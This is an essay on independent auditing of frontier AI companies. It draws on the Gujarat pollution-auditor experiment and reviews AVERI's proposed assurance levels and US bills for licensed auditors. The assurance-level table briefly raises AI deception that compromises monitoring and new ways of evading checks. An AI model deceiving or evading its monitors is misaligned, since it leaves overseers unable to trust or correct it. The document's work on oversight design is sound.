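The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the limit for airborne particles, while the repeat measurements showed that only 41% were. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particle readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, where they would pass without looking suspiciously good.

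About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than those in the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. For one common measure of water pollution, that would be a fall of about 43 milligrams per litre, compared with an average of 191 and a legal limit of 30. The improvement was mainly in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group enlarge the estimate, which drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 if their readings are capped.

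The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because most of the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest plants. These plants had the most to lose from an honest report, because the regulator seldom took severe action against a plant slightly over the limit, but threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of its actions against plants over ten times the limit.

### Which change did the work

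Every plant in the new system got all the changes at once, so the experiment cannot show how much random assignment, the central pool or the repeat measurements each contributed. Duflo and colleagues doubt that some of these changes would work alone. A plant that still chose its auditor could keep looking for a lenient one even if a central pool paid the fee, and better-paid auditors could take the extra money without reporting more accurately if nobody checked their readings.

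In the experiment, several audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported compliance 18 percentage points less often under the new one. The improvement therefore did not come merely from better firms joining the scheme or from firms having more money to spend on their work.

The evidence that the accuracy bonus helped is weaker. When it began, reported pollution at plants in the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to other plants. But the bonus started everywhere at the same time, so something else that changed at the new year could have caused part of the rise. Two years is also a short period, and the researchers warn that the colleges might eventually have colluded with the auditors.

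### From chimneys to AI models

Repeat measurement is the hardest part to copy. A second team could visit the same chimney with the same equipment, and a large gap between the two readings counted against the auditor. A judgement that a model's risk is low can't be remeasured in this way. For instance, METR's estimate of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up depended heavily on the method of analysis. If a validator's pay depended on matching a second opinion of that kind, the safest strategy would be to guess what the other validator would say.

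Many claims in an AI audit are easier to check. A second tester can rerun a hijacking test or find out whether a company's misuse filters were on. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an oversight body could have a separate auditor redo an audit with equivalent access. A sensible scheme would be to repeat the factual checks at random, have two validators report separately on the judgements, and publish any disagreement.

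Random checks are weaker for AI because there are few AI companies to audit. Each Gujarat audit visit had a 20% chance of being repeated as a check, so an auditor who invented readings on ten visits had about an 89% chance of being checked at least once. At the same rate, an auditor who softened a single report on an AI company would have only a 20% chance of being checked. To deter that auditor equally well, the overseer would have to recheck part of almost every report.

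Random assignment also needs interchangeable auditors. In the experiment's first year, 42 firms were auditing plants, and the new system attracted more offers than it could use. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that nonprofits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff evaluating the safety of the most capable AI. These organisations also specialise (SecureBio in biological risks, Apollo Research mainly in deception), so a lottery could easily send the wrong one. It would be better for an outside body to appoint a lead auditor for several years and let the auditor hire specialists. Duflo and colleagues suggest terms longer than a year where auditors need time to learn a client's business.

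Changing who pays is easier. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that the leading AI companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, much like Gujarat's pool. But if companies still chose their own auditors, an auditor who wanted the next job would still have a reason to be lenient. The need for access creates the same pressure, even without payment. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may avoid awkward findings so that a developer will let them see its future models.

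### AVERI's four levels

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026, according to Fortune (2026). The nonprofit promotes outside audits of leading AI companies. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, its staff and dozens of co-authors propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence to place in an audit.

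| Level | Length | Access | What it could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, plus a few internal documents | Anything the company hides; gaps between its policies and its practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2: moderate | Months or more | Some model internals, samples of training logs, safety documents, staff interviews | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
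| 3: high | Several years | All models, with authority to examine any decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Also computer hardware, with unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year |

The cost figures are loose estimates. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all developers of frontier AI and level 2 soon for the most advanced ones. In January 2026, they considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible. METR's team inside Anthropic seems to have access between levels 2 and 3.

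The levels measure how hard it would be for a company to mislead its auditor, which is what a reader needs to know. The payment rules are less convincing because they require someone other than the company to pay the auditor only from level 3 up. At levels 1 and 2 the auditor relies more on the company's word and has more room to be generous, so independent payment would be at least as useful there. The paper calls for progress by the end of 2026 on other ways to pay auditors, including insurers, a regulator's fund or an industry levy, but it does not choose one.

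### Bills for licensed auditors

Several US legislatures have considered independent verification organisations (IVOs), private AI auditors that a government licenses or designates. California has gone furthest, with Governor Gavin Newsom signing two AI auditing laws on 9 September 2026 (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026).

| Measure | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | State designates IVOs | Law; application rules and criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
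| California AB 1405 | Creates a register of AI auditors and bars unregistered ones from audits of compliance with state law | Law; register and ban due by 1 January 2029 |
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | Would require audits of large developers by licensed IVOs twice a year | Discussion draft released 4 June 2026 |
| Ohio HB 628 | Would let the attorney general license IVOs and revoke licences | Introduced in the House |
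| Virginia HB 797 | Orders a study of whether an IVO system is feasible | Law since 1 July 2026 |

Digital Policy Alert's *Operational licence requirement for independent verification organisation* (2026) lists the federal draft as under deliberation. The detail about twice-yearly audits comes from *Who Are Independent Verification Organizations and What Do They Audit?*, a summary by the software vendor Airia. An earlier version of Virginia's bill (Virginia General Assembly, 2026) would have required the state's technology agency to license IVOs, but legislators settled for the study, which PolicyRisk summarises.

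The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) does not require any developer to hire an IVO. A developer that hires one may pay it market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. That rule would not have fixed Gujarat's problem, because an auditor paid a flat fee still wants the client to hire it again.

| | Gujarat experiment | AVERI's proposal | California's SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
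| Who appoints | Researchers, at random | The company, under standard terms meant to limit shopping around | The company, if it wants an IVO |
| Who pays | Central pool | The company or others; never the company from level 3 | The company may |
| Access | Three visits a year | Increases with the level | Left to the contract |
| After a bad report | Regulator can fine or close the plant | Board and sometimes a regulator see the full report; disputes can go to arbitration | No required response |

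In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, SB 813 makes the fact that an audit took place relevant but not conclusive. A developer could therefore cite an audit in its defence without having fixed what the auditor found, although the plaintiff would presumably ask to see the report.

The companies' voluntary promises also let them choose their own auditors, as does the EU's code of practice. Leading AI companies agreed with the White House to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

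### Cost and capture

A million dollars for a level 2 audit is a small expense for a company that trains the most capable models, but it could stop a start-up from launching a product. Brundage and colleagues accept this, suggest cheaper audits where mistakes would do less harm, and expect automation to lower the price. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, raised a different objection to California's laws. It said the state was creating its own audit regime while national and international standards were still developing, so companies might face conflicting rules. SB 813 partly addresses this by requiring the state to accept, where practicable, equivalent audits from elsewhere.

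Auditors in Gujarat came to serve the companies they checked, a problem known as capture. AVERI proposes public registers of conflicts of interest, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and limits on how much of an auditor's income comes from one client. AVERI also proposes an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modelled on the US board that has overseen company auditors since the Enron scandal.

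These are useful protections, but Gujarat also had certificates, limits on repeat business and a threat to strike off dishonest auditors, and its auditors still made up readings. It lacked someone who regularly checked their work. An overseer of AI auditors would need the staff and access to redo audits, and would have to recruit from the same few hundred people. The proposers also have an interest in the outcome, since their co-authors include employees of METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that could do the audits.

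Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, also asks who audits the auditors under the White House accord. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from a rule requiring accreditation, but the accord's critics can want an answer without sharing that interest.

### Leaks and false reassurance

An auditor who can examine a model's internals could leak them or have them stolen. Auditors who work for several companies might also carry ideas from one to another. Random assignment or frequent rotation would let more people see each company's secrets. AVERI proposes having auditors work on company premises or on monitored devices, and splitting sensitive material among them. Software can also let auditors run tests without seeing the model itself. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

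These precautions protect secrets but somewhat weaken the audit. If each auditor sees only one part of a company, nobody may notice that two safeguards depend on the same assumption. At least the lead auditor should see all the evidence.

False reassurance is harder to prevent, because people remember the word "audited" more easily than the limits of the audit. Brundage and colleagues concede that a level 1 engagement would not count as an audit under some standards in other industries. They want every report to state its level and assumptions, and to become invalid when the model or its safeguards change materially. That would help careful readers, but a company's advertisement would probably mention the audit and leave out the level. A regulator could require companies to state the level whenever they mention an audit, and could give level 1 a plainer name, such as "limited review".
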